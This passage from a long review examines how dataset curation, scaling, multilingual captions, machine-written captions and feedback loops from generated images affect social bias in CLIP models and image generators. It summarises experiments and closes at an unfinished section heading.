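A gap of 38.8 points means that SigLIP chose the same gender in about 69% of pairs, and a gap of 29.9 means 65%. Balancing reduced the worst association by only 12% to 28%, although it was meant to remove the link between gender and occupation from the training data. The average occupation may have improved more. This test also used the version of the data with the extra conditions, which had been less effective against association bias. Even so, the result supports the researchers' conclusion that balancing helps but isn't enough alone.

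### Adding captions in other languages

The CommonPool audit found that CLIP filtering strongly favours English captions, and many curators drop the rest. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested how dropping them affects the trained model. The researchers trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: only the pairs with English captions, all pairs in their original languages, and all pairs with the captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models per version to check that chance didn't explain the differences.

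The table compares the English-only models with those trained on the translated data. The first four tests use pictures from many parts of the world, and the last three are standard benchmarks:

| Test | English only | All pairs, translated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
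| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 70.0% | +1.7 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.9% | 37.8% | −5.1 |

An English-only model misidentified Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, while a model trained on the global data identified it correctly. On Dollar Street, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest households fell from 32.5 to 27.4 points. But accuracy fell for household items from Europe and North America, and it hardly changed for the concepts chosen by Tamil and Swahili speakers.

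The researchers also tested how well each model's image vectors could be used to identify where a picture was taken. They trained a simple classifier to name the country from at most 25 example pictures per country. On GeoDE, its accuracy was 23.2% with vectors from the English-only models and 36.5% with vectors from the translated version. This difference is much larger than those in object recognition, perhaps because a chair is easy to recognise without knowing where it is.

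The pictures in ImageNet and COCO come mostly from Western countries, so a curator who looked only at those benchmarks would conclude that the English-only data was better. DataComp's main measure was ImageNet accuracy, and methods chosen by that measure can favour English without anyone intending it. Crossmodal-3600, a benchmark with captions in 36 languages, didn't solve the problem, because the three kinds of model did equally well on it when the researchers used English captions or translations. Pouget and colleagues suspect that tourists took many of its pictures of non-Western countries.

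Mixing the datasets reduced the trade-off. A model trained on equal parts of the English-only and translated data scored 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet, with about four-fifths of the gain on landmarks and a third of the loss on ImageNet. The main results also held after the researchers removed about 60% of the data with an image-text match filter trained on global data. Match filtering therefore doesn't have to cancel the benefit of including other languages.

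These experiments measure whether a model recognises things from different places, not whether it stereotypes people. Pouget and colleagues make this distinction and leave the connection between the two for later research. A generator trained on the global data might draw a wider range of kitchens but still draw mostly women in them.

### Enlarging LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from the larger LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A hate-speech classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The higher rate in the larger dataset counts against some developers' hope that size would make up for careless curation because good captions would outweigh bad ones.

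The flagged share was therefore about 15% higher in the larger dataset. The researchers give a more cautious figure of 12%, based on the closest ends of the two confidence intervals. These shares imply that the number of flagged captions rose from about 1.2 million to 8 million.

The datasets differed in filtering as well as size. LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the increase. They also suggest that the larger scrape may have drawn on worse websites. LAION published the CLIP score of every pair, so researchers could test the threshold explanation by counting only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.3. Stricter filtering may not remove the problem, since *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) found traces of hateful text even after conservative filtering.

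The team then compared two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. They gave the models the portraits in the Chicago Face Database and eight possible captions. One described "a human being", and the other seven described an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person.

| Label chosen | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
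|---|---|---|
| "Human being", all faces | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| "Criminal", Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| "Criminal", Black men | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The model trained on more data scored slightly higher on ImageNet (75.4% compared with 73.9%), so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

The changes in the table are dramatic, but the test can turn a small difference in similarity into a large difference in labels. The model must pick one of the eight captions, and its confidence in each is proportional to

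e^(100 × cosine similarity)

If the similarity to "criminal" rises by 0.01 relative to "human being", the odds of "criminal" increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). When two captions have nearly the same score, a small shift can change the chosen label for most of a group. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, a different sentence template or another model design could reverse the results.

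The two models also differed in how long they trained. The LAION-400M model was trained on about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, and the other on about 32 billion. In the balancing experiments, longer training on the original data strengthened the association between gender and occupation. Longer training could also have strengthened the association between race and crime here, even if the two datasets were equally biased.

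*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. With the larger dataset, the larger models labelled more Black and Latino people as criminals, but the smaller models labelled fewer. These results are more complicated than the claim in the Mozilla Foundation's press release, *New Research* (2024), that a larger dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals.

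The two studies are good evidence that scale doesn't reliably remove racial bias, but much weaker evidence that scale causes it. To isolate the effect of size, researchers could train identical models for the same number of steps on random samples of different sizes from the same dataset.

### From CLIP to image generators

A change in CLIP's biases can affect an image generator when developers use CLIP to filter the training data or encode the prompt. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied facial impression bias, the tendency to infer traits such as trustworthiness from a face. The larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of this bias resembled its structure in people. Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP as a text encoder also had facial impression biases.

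That makes some transfer from CLIP to generators plausible, but we can't infer how much. A generator also learns from its own training images and captions, and guidance can exaggerate what it has learned, so halving an association in CLIP wouldn't necessarily halve it in the generated pictures. None of the experiments on balancing, language or LAION's size trained a generator with the altered data or the resulting CLIP model.

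### Keeping the images that filters discard

In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on different amounts of the same data. Their method keeps the images that a quality filter would remove and gives the generator each image's quality scores along with its caption during training. They scored 110 million images for aesthetics, watermarks, sharpness, amount of detail and brightness.

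The scores have to become vectors before the generator can use them. For aesthetics, the researchers placed ten fixed points on the scale, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the generator learned a vector for each. An image's score then determines a weighted mix of these vectors, with weights proportional to

e^(−(score − point)² / (2 × 0.5²))

An image with a score of 6.5 gets about 79% of its mix from the vector at 6.5 and 11% from each neighbouring vector. A score of 6.6 gives nearly the same mix, so the generator can learn that the two scores are similar.

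A user or developer can ask for a high aesthetic score and no watermark when generating an image. A version of the method that takes more compute applies separate guidance to each score, strengthening its effect much as ordinary guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt.

Liang and colleagues trained the same type of generator on subsets selected with different filter thresholds. On the measures that developers use to justify very strict filtering, keeping only about 5% of the images gave the worst results of these subsets and keeping about 65% gave the best. Training on all the images without quality labels was worse than keeping 65%, but training on all of them with the labels beat the filtered subsets for the same amount of computation.

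Those measures were GenEval and DPG, which test how well pictures follow the prompt, and FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set of 30,000 Midjourney images. None of them records gender, race, age or country. *LACON* is evidence that discarded images can improve a generator, but it doesn't show whether keeping them makes the people in generated pictures more diverse.

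There is also reason to doubt that labelling pictures with aesthetic scores, instead of filtering them, would reduce the bias. Suppose an aesthetic filter raises posed portraits from 30% to 46% of the pictures of women, as in the earlier invented example. A generator that had learned the labelled data perfectly would also draw 46% portraits when asked for women with a high aesthetic score, because it would reproduce the pictures with that label. The same preference would come from the request instead of the filter. With labels, though, a user could request a lower score and get something closer to the full collection.

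Liang and colleagues trained generators on 5%, 65% and all of the data. Researchers could test how filtering affects bias simply by giving these generators the same occupation prompts and counting the people from each social group in the images.

### Why matching the target share may not be enough

Suppose a developer wants women's share of generated pictures in each occupation to match US labour statistics. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that giving the training data the same shares isn't enough, and that no current training method reliably produces the desired result. They call on researchers to study how behaviour develops during training instead of patching finished models.

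The works they cite support the claim to different degrees. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) concerns classifiers, which, unlike generators, have to commit to one answer. Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of Stable Diffusion with LAION is more relevant because it shows that the share among all captions can be the wrong share to set.

If a developer balanced LAION's pictures of mechanics but the captions still revealed gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men, women's share among the captions without gender words would be

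0.5 × 0.32 / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 31%

A generator that learned this balanced data perfectly would therefore draw women in only about 31% of its pictures for "a photo of a mechanic". The M4 algorithm might avoid much of this problem because it balances gender in captions and images together. Another solution would be machine-written captions that mention gender equally often for women and men.

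Experiments by Roos and colleagues point to another difficulty, which is that the settings used to generate images also change how often a feature appears in them. In one test with coloured digits, 90% of the training images had the usual background colour for their digit. The share among generated images was below 90% with few noise-removal steps and above 90% with many.

In that test, the number of steps mattered only when the program added fresh noise along the way. Noise added near the beginning or end of the process had almost no effect, which suggests that the generator determines the colour somewhere in between. Roos and colleagues propose that fresh noise can shift an unfinished image from one possible outcome to another. Since most outcomes have the common colour, an image is more likely to move towards it than away from it.

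This explanation is incomplete at best, because with Stable Diffusion 2.1, more steps produced more male lawyers even without fresh noise. The researchers also suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors, which lead some images to rarer outcomes. The paper gives the share of training faces that fit the bias as 95% in the text but 99.5% in a chart caption, so the exact point at which reduction becomes amplification is unclear for faces.

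Roos and colleagues suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model has learned. But users see images made with whatever settings a product uses. A developer who adjusted the training data to get the right share at one setting could get a different share after changing the number of steps or the strength of guidance.

Changing the data can still have an effect. If a generator exaggerates bias in a predictable way, a developer could adjust the training data to compensate. For example, if a generator cubes the odds in its data, training data with 25% women, or odds of 1 to 3, would produce only 1 woman for every 27 men, or 3.6%. To generate 25% women, the odds in the data would have to be the cube root of 1/3, or about 0.69, which means 41% women.

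Nobody knows the right formula for a given generator, and it may vary by occupation. Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Roos and colleagues trained text-to-image models on data with different shares of women to find out. Biderman and colleagues suggest measuring bias in versions of a model saved during training, so that developers can adjust the data before training ends. In the experiments with M4, CLIP's associations between gender and occupation changed only gradually, which suggests that developers would have to start early.

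## Why training on generated images could compound bias

People post generated images online, and developers collect online images to train new models, so a skew that one generator adds can enter another generator's training data. If this repeats, it forms a feedback loop. How much the loop increases bias depends on how much generated material enters each round of training and on who or what selects it.

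### How generated images reach the next model

Developers have the least control over generated images that arrive with a web scrape. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found such images in LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset. The share of generated images has presumably grown since, but no estimate appears to exist for the whole web.

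The closest figure is for text, not images. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, the web archive used to build LAION and CommonPool, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The estimate comes from running AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, many of them run by small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

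AI-generated content may make up a larger share of online images than of online text. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that about 12% of the images in a sample of election posts on X were AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the texts. But the sample covers only one topic on one platform, and a tenth of the people who shared generated images accounted for 80% of them.

Some developers try to remove generated images from their training data. *LPM* (2026), which describes a video restoration system, explains that these images often have overly smooth surfaces and too little fine detail, which could teach the model artificial textures. Checking by eye wouldn't work well. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people trying to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures were right 54% of the time, although Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases.

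Other developers add generated images on purpose, often from a stronger model. Three openly licensed generators made 13.8 million, or about 13%, of the images in MONET. Wang and colleagues trained Bridge, a language model that can also produce images, on their filtered LAION-5B images and pictures from GPT-4o, FLUX and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. They used generated pictures heavily in the last and smallest stage of training. In the experiments on balancing CLIP's data, the last examples a model was trained on largely determined its overall balance between women and men. If generators behave the same way, these pictures could have a disproportionately large influence on Bridge.

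Some developers filter AI-generated images out of their scraped data but add generated images of their own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, describe how Alibaba screened scraped images for signs of AI generation while building a corpus of 440 million pictures. The same team fine-tuned generators such as FLUX.2 to make before-and-after pairs for teaching image editing, including make-up edits and virtual clothes fitting.

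Problems are hard to detect with standard quality measures. Aubin and colleagues trained six small generators on ImageNet pictures, replacing between 0% and 100% of them with pictures from a version of FLUX.2. They measured how much ten pictures made from the same prompt differed. The score stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 with up to 75% generated data and fell to 0.47 only when all of it was generated. However, the score doesn't measure who is in the pictures, and the experiment covered only one round of training.

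### Captions written by another model

Even real photographs now usually enter training with machine-written captions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rewriting captions with vision-language models as standard in the industry. The developers of Bridge, Alibaba's generators and *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) all use this method. Machine-written captions are probably the most common way for one model's output to enter another's training data.

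*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2024) tested whether rewritten captions are more stereotyped than human ones. It used COCO photographs, which have human-written captions, and three rewriting methods. In ShareGPT4V, GPT-4 with vision describes the picture at length. In FuseCap and CapsFusion, ChatGPT merges the original caption with the output of other vision models.

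| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Wrong gender | Stereotype score | Gap in objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 11 | 0% | 0 | 7.0 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.4% | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 3.2% | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 2.5% | 17.4 | 24.9 |

The stereotype score measures how much better a classifier can guess a person's gender from the rewritten captions than from the human ones, so the human captions score 0 by definition. The last column compares how reliably the captions mention an object when it appears with a man versus a woman, averaged over 80 kinds of object. ShareGPT4V's captions, for example, mentioned handbags much more reliably in pictures of men than in pictures of women.

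Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias, but the evidence is mixed. A 166-token caption has room to describe hair and clothing, which help a classifier guess gender even if the description is accurate, so part of the stereotype score may reflect length. The almost perfect correlation they report between detail and bias rests on only four sets of captions. The captions that give the wrong gender are stronger evidence of bias.

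The researchers then trained a captioning model, not an image generator, on each set. They report that training on rewritten captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average, but not on every measure. With ShareGPT4V, the gap in objects mentioned grew from 24.9 to 30.5, while the stereotype score fell from 17.4 to 14.3.

A newer captioning model did better on a different test. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3-8B describe the people they had found in LAION-400M, with instructions to be objective. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the captions contained one of their crime-related words. Such words were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people. In the original alt text, the changes they reported for these two groups (+206% and −22%) imply a ratio of about

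3.06 / 0.78 = 3.9

Rewriting therefore seems to have weakened this association, although the two counts aren't exactly comparable. The captions were also more positive than the alt text. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the captioning model added little bias, but they couldn't fully separate its associations from what the pictures show, such as armed conflict.

Both results are relevant to MONET because its four captioning models include InternVL3-8B and a model trained on ShareGPT4V's captions. Using several models reduces the effect of any one model's tendencies, but not of those they share. Neither study counted how often the captions state the gender of female and male engineers, which would matter most for a prompt such as "a photo of an engineer".

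There is less evidence on race. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers had vision-language models alter portraits to suggest a particular ethnicity or sexual orientation. They then asked for a short character sketch of the person, including a job and hobbies, without mentioning the alteration. Stereotypes about sexual orientation reappeared in the sketches. Stereotypes can therefore pass from a generated picture into text, but asking a model to invent a biography encourages them far more than asking for a caption does.

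### When a loop stays stable

Developers worried about feedback loops before image generators became popular. Google researchers watermarked the output of their translation system so they could avoid training on it later. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) identifies when such a loop remains stable.

In this model, the first system learns only from examples that people have labelled. In each later round, people label m new examples and the current system labels k more. The developer adds both sets to the old data and trains a new system on all of it. The model tracks some measure of bias, such as the share of cooking pictures labelled as showing a woman.

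The result depends on the calibration error δ, the most by which a system's bias can differ from that of its own training data. A system that reproduces its data's skew exactly has a δ of 0. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias can never move further from that of the human-labelled data than

(m + k) / m × δ

The factor comes from the system relearning its own errors. Suppose the loop has settled at a total error of e. A fraction k / (m + k) of the new data carries that error, and training adds up to δ, so in the worst case

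e = δ + k / (m + k) × e

Solving for e shows that the total error is at most twice δ if people label half of the new examples, and at most five times δ if they label a fifth. Without any new human data, the error has no upper limit.

Taori and Hashimoto point out that a classifier makes the next dataset more skewed if it always gives the most likely answer, while a system that gives each answer as often as it appears in its training data leaves the skew unchanged.

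They tested the theory on three tasks:

- **Animals and vehicles.** Half of the pictures in the training set showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Its accuracy improved at the same time.
- **People's activities.** The researchers selected activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, about 70% overall. The first classifier already labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% machine labels and 95% with 50%. Activities with a male majority became more male.
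- **Text.** A small language model completed sentences. When it sampled its words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the likeliest completion, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the bound allows.

In the second test, the calibration error was about 20 points, so even the smaller factor of 2 puts the limit at 70% + 40% = 110%, which is above the maximum possible value of 100%. Most of the increase also came before the loop began. The first round of training added 20 points, and the next 16 rounds added only 5 to 7 more, partly because the figure could not rise much further.

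Image generators draw samples, which should keep δ small, although strong guidance can raise it. In the fairest comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still amplified bias by 4.35 points. If δ is 4.35, the limit is 8.7 points when half of the new data is fresh and about 22 points when a fifth is. These figures are rough because 4.35 is an average over occupations and the theorem requires a maximum.

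The theorem also assumes that the inputs never change. In the image experiments, the pictures always came from the same source and the model supplied only the labels, which is closer to rewriting captions than to training on generated pictures. The theorem also assumes that nobody chooses which of the model's outputs to keep.

### When people keep the outputs they prefer

People rarely publish everything a generator produces. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures, consists of these enlarged versions. Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens when each new model is trained on pictures selected this way.

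Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces picture x, and r(x) the score a selector would give it. The model makes K pictures, and the selector picks one of them with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K pictures)

If the next model learns the selected pictures perfectly, its probabilities are

new p(x) = p(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the average of

K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 pictures)

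taken over all the pictures that x might compete with. H is above 1 for pictures that tend to beat their competitors and below 1 for the rest. It can't exceed K, so a choice among four can at most quadruple a picture's probability in one round. With a very large number of candidates, the rule becomes simpler:

new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

If the selector scores every picture of a man slightly higher than every picture of a woman, pictures of men pass the filter at a higher rate, and the ratio of men to women grows by the same factor each round.

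Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a generator is repeatedly retrained on selected pictures from its own output, the average of e^r, where r is a picture's score, rises each round until only the highest-scoring kinds of picture remain. The rise is fastest when scores vary most. The loop drifts even if the generator learns perfectly, with zero calibration error, because the selected pictures aren't a fair sample of what it produces. Accurate learning keeps the loop stable only if nobody selects the outputs, or if the selection is unrelated to the people in them.

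The researchers illustrated the theory on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 of them and trained the model again. When the selector favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the selector favoured any picture that a classifier could identify with confidence. The model still produced the ten kinds in increasingly unequal numbers, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A reward model that scores pictures for quality could create social bias in the same way if it tends to rate some groups higher.

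Adding real data limits the drift. If a share s of each round's training data is generated and selected, the rule is

new p(x) = (1 − s) × real p(x) + s × p(x) × H(x)

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a fixed distance of the real data, provided s is below 1/K, or 25% for a choice among four. The selector still keeps the average of e^r above its value in the real data. On CIFAR-10, with two-thirds real data and selection by confidence, the ten image classes remained roughly equally common.

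*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that real data pulled the model back towards the original mix, but that a limited amount did not protect it against people who chose pictures to mislead it.

Preferences can also change as people see more generated pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving the selector's preferences slightly towards the model's average output in each round. Without real data, a kind of picture that starts with a large enough advantage eventually replaces all the others, so the outcome depends on the starting point. With enough real data, the outcome is the same regardless of the starting point. Preferences about gender could plausibly shift this way, since people who searched for occupations in Google Images gave more gendered ratings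 afterwards, but Wei and colleagues tested their theory on objects and news topics.

### A worked example of the loop

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Men start at 58.7% of the people shown, their share of the faces in CommonPool. The model copies its training data exactly. In each round, a filter passes pictures of men 1.153 times as often as pictures of women, the ratio that Hong and colleagues' audit implies for CLIP filtering. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of men to women by 1.153. After five rounds the odds are

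0.587 / 0.413 × 1.153⁵ = 2.90

or 74% men. The table compares this with two loops in which half of each round's data is fresh from the web. In one of them the filter applies to all the data, and in the other, as in the rule by Ferbach and colleagues, only to the generated half.

| Round | All data generated | Half fresh, all data filtered | Half fresh, only generated half filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
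| Start | 58.7% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 65.1% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Eventually | 100% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The fresh data changes the outcome from a complete takeover by men to a moderate increase that soon stops.

These figures are sensitive to the ratio. With generated data only, the confidence interval from the CommonPool audit's second labelling method (about 1.01 to 1.21) corresponds to 60% to 79% men after five rounds. The ratio also comes from web photographs with alt text, whereas generated pictures usually match their prompts well whoever is in them. A match filter might therefore remove few generated pictures and pass women and men at more similar rates. Other filters, perhaps including LAION's aesthetic predictor, could pass pictures of women more often than pictures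 of men. If a second filter did so by a factor of 1.153, it would cancel out the match filter's effect.

The example also assumes that the prompts leave gender open. MONET's prompts came from captions and an existing collection, so the gender balance of its generated images depends partly on how often those prompts specify a woman or a man. A generator that exaggerates patterns in its data, for instance because of strong guidance, would drift faster than one that reproduces them.

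The amount of fresh data matters most. The "fresh" half has to stay at 58.7% men, but a new scrape will also contain some generated images, which lowers the share of real images without the developer noticing. If only 10% of each round's data were fresh and the filter applied to everything, men's share would settle at about 81%. With 87% fresh data, roughly the proportion in MONET, it would settle at 62.6%, only half a percentage point higher than after one filtering pass over web images alone.

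## What experiments with generated training data have found

Taori and Hashimoto derived a bound that limits the bias in a feedback loop if people supply enough new data in each round. Selecting outputs, however, can in theory push the bias steadily in one direction. In experiments, bias often grew when researchers trained each model only on its predecessor's output. When they kept the real data or stopped after one round, bias grew on some measures and shrank on others.

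### Generators trained only on their predecessors' images

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, in which each generator learned from images made by the one before. Two of their four datasets contained handwritten digits and house numbers, coloured red or green to stand in for social groups. The others were CelebA, with 202,599 pictures of celebrities, and FairFace, which is roughly balanced by gender and race. The chains ran for 40 generations on the digits and 5 to 10 on the faces. In each generation, classifiers trained on the original data labelled 1,000 generated images.

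Men made up 42% of the CelebA pictures and eventually 0% of the generated ones. Wyllie and colleagues call this the erasure of the "minoritized" group, but they gave men that label because men were the group that disappeared. Faces labelled attractive also became rarer, although they had been a slight majority (51%). In the FairFace chain, the images deteriorated badly, but the balance of women and men remained stable. The researchers conclude that chains of generators converge to the majority, but they also found it difficult to predict which kinds of image would come to dominate.

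A loop can lose a rare group by chance alone. If 1% of a generator's pictures show a certain group and the next model trains on 200 of them, the probability that none shows the group is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13, or 13%

The group is then unlikely to return without real data. A group as large as 42% can't vanish this way within ten rounds unless the samples are tiny, so the generators' errors must explain most of the loss in CelebA.

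Those errors were large. The researchers used small variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that compresses and reconstructs images, often with blurry results. Within one to five generations, the generated faces were useless for training a classifier. By the time men had disappeared, the classifier was probably judging the gender of badly distorted faces. The experiment shows that a closed loop can eliminate a large group, but it is weak evidence of how fast this would happen with a modern generator.

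A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could miss such a drift. In a related test on the coloured digits, the researchers kept the images fixed and trained each classifier on the previous one's labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fairness gap was below 0.06 when they measured each classifier against its predecessor, but eventually exceeded 0.2 when they measured against the original data.

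### Repairing the loop by sampling

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a repair called STAR, which chooses a more balanced batch of images for each training step. For CelebA, a batch has 64 images, and the four combinations of gender and attractiveness each get a quota of 16. The program works as follows:

1. It draws 80 images from the previous generator, 25% more than it needs.
2. Classifiers label each image.
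3. The program fills each quota as far as it can.
4. It fills any remaining places at random.

If one combination makes up 10% of the generator's output, the 80 images include about eight examples of it, half the quota. If the generator no longer produces that combination, the program has no examples of it to select, so selection needs to start before that happens.

STAR preserved the balance better in all four datasets when applied to the generators, but it didn't achieve equal shares in CelebA. It also failed to restore the smallest racial groups in FairFace, because the first generator already produced too few of their faces. The race labels are weak evidence, however, since the classifier was right only 62% of the time on real photographs. Another drawback of oversampling is that a rare group's images may pass through the loop more often and pick up more of its errors.

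### Newer image generators drift in different directions

A medical experiment with newer models also found demographic drift. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained generators of chest X-rays on their own output. The first images were nearly balanced by gender, but by the fourth generation most showed men and the range of ages had narrowed towards the middle. Rare but serious findings such as a collapsed lung also disappeared. Chest X-rays don't show occupations or clothing, so the drift doesn't necessarily reflect the stereotypes found in web images.

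*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports a drift towards young, female-looking and lighter-skinned people when one model drew a picture, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. Nobody retrained either model, so the drift came from passing content between them. The same drift could happen when developers caption generated pictures by machine and use the captions to generate more pictures.

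CelebA faces became female, X-rays became male, and the picture-and-description loop moved towards young women. These results don't fit a simple rule that loops favour men or the initial majority group.

### Biographies from a language model

The most carefully controlled evidence that bias compounds comes from experiments on text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 occupations equally. They then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one, so about half of the text was generated. In the other, the model generated each biography in full from three human-written examples.

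To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for women and men in each occupation and combined the differences into one figure, in percentage points. A control model continued training on the human biographies.

| Extra rounds | Human text only | Generated from human openings | Generated from examples |
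|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The control makes it unlikely that longer training alone caused the increase. With human openings, the model's accuracy for male nurses started 9 points below its accuracy for female nurses and was 43 points below after five rounds. In the version with examples, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model was making more mistakes overall, which can narrow a gap without making the model fairer.

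Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general quality does. After the first round with human openings, the gap had grown by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had only gone from 42.1% to 42.0%. MMLU scores fell substantially in later rounds, but they fell almost as much in the control, so repeated training on a small dataset probably caused most of that loss. This suggests that ordinary quality tests can miss growing bias, although the result comes from one small model and doesn't involve images.

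### One round with Stable Diffusion images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) expected generated images to amplify bias but found no consistent effect. They took 2.77 million captioned web images from CC3M, a Google dataset, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a replacement for each image from its caption. They then replaced a random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the originals and trained an open version of CLIP three times on each mixture.

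They measured the differences between groups in three ways:

- **Retrieval** tests how often the model finds the right picture for a caption.
- **Self-similarity** measures how close together the model's vectors for pictures of one group are. Vectors for a group that is rare in the training data tend to be closer together.
- **Person preference** measures how often a picture matches "a photo of a person" better than a description that names the group.

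The table shows how the gap between groups changed as the share of generated images rose:

| Test | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CC3M | Narrowed | Widened | Unchanged | No clear trend |
| Retrieval, COCO | No clear trend | Not tested | No clear trend | Not tested |
| Self-similarity | Narrowed | Narrowed | Not tested | No clear trend |
| Person preference | No clear trend | No clear trend | Not tested | No clear trend |

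About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend, and the results for age moved in opposite directions on two tests. Some groups were too small to measure reliably. The CC3M test images included 2,231 of White people but only 16 of Middle Eastern people, so one image could change the retrieval score for Middle Eastern people by six points.

The researchers then trained two captioning models on COCO with the same replacement shares. They measured leakage, which works like the stereotype score for rewritten captions but covers skin tone as well as gender. They masked any words that named the group before calculating it.

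| Generated images | Skin tone, ClipCap | Skin tone, Transformer | Gender, ClipCap | Gender, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Skin-tone leakage in the captioner ClipCap rose from 1.1 to 3.1, the clearest sign of amplification in this part of the study. But more than half of that increase came in the last step, when the remaining real images were removed and caption quality dropped sharply. Skin-tone leakage in the second captioner varied by 1.6 points without a trend, so ClipCap's 2-point rise isn't much larger than the apparent noise. The second captioner's gender leakage doubled when 20% of the images were generated, but was below its starting value when all of them were.

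### Classifiers trained over several rounds

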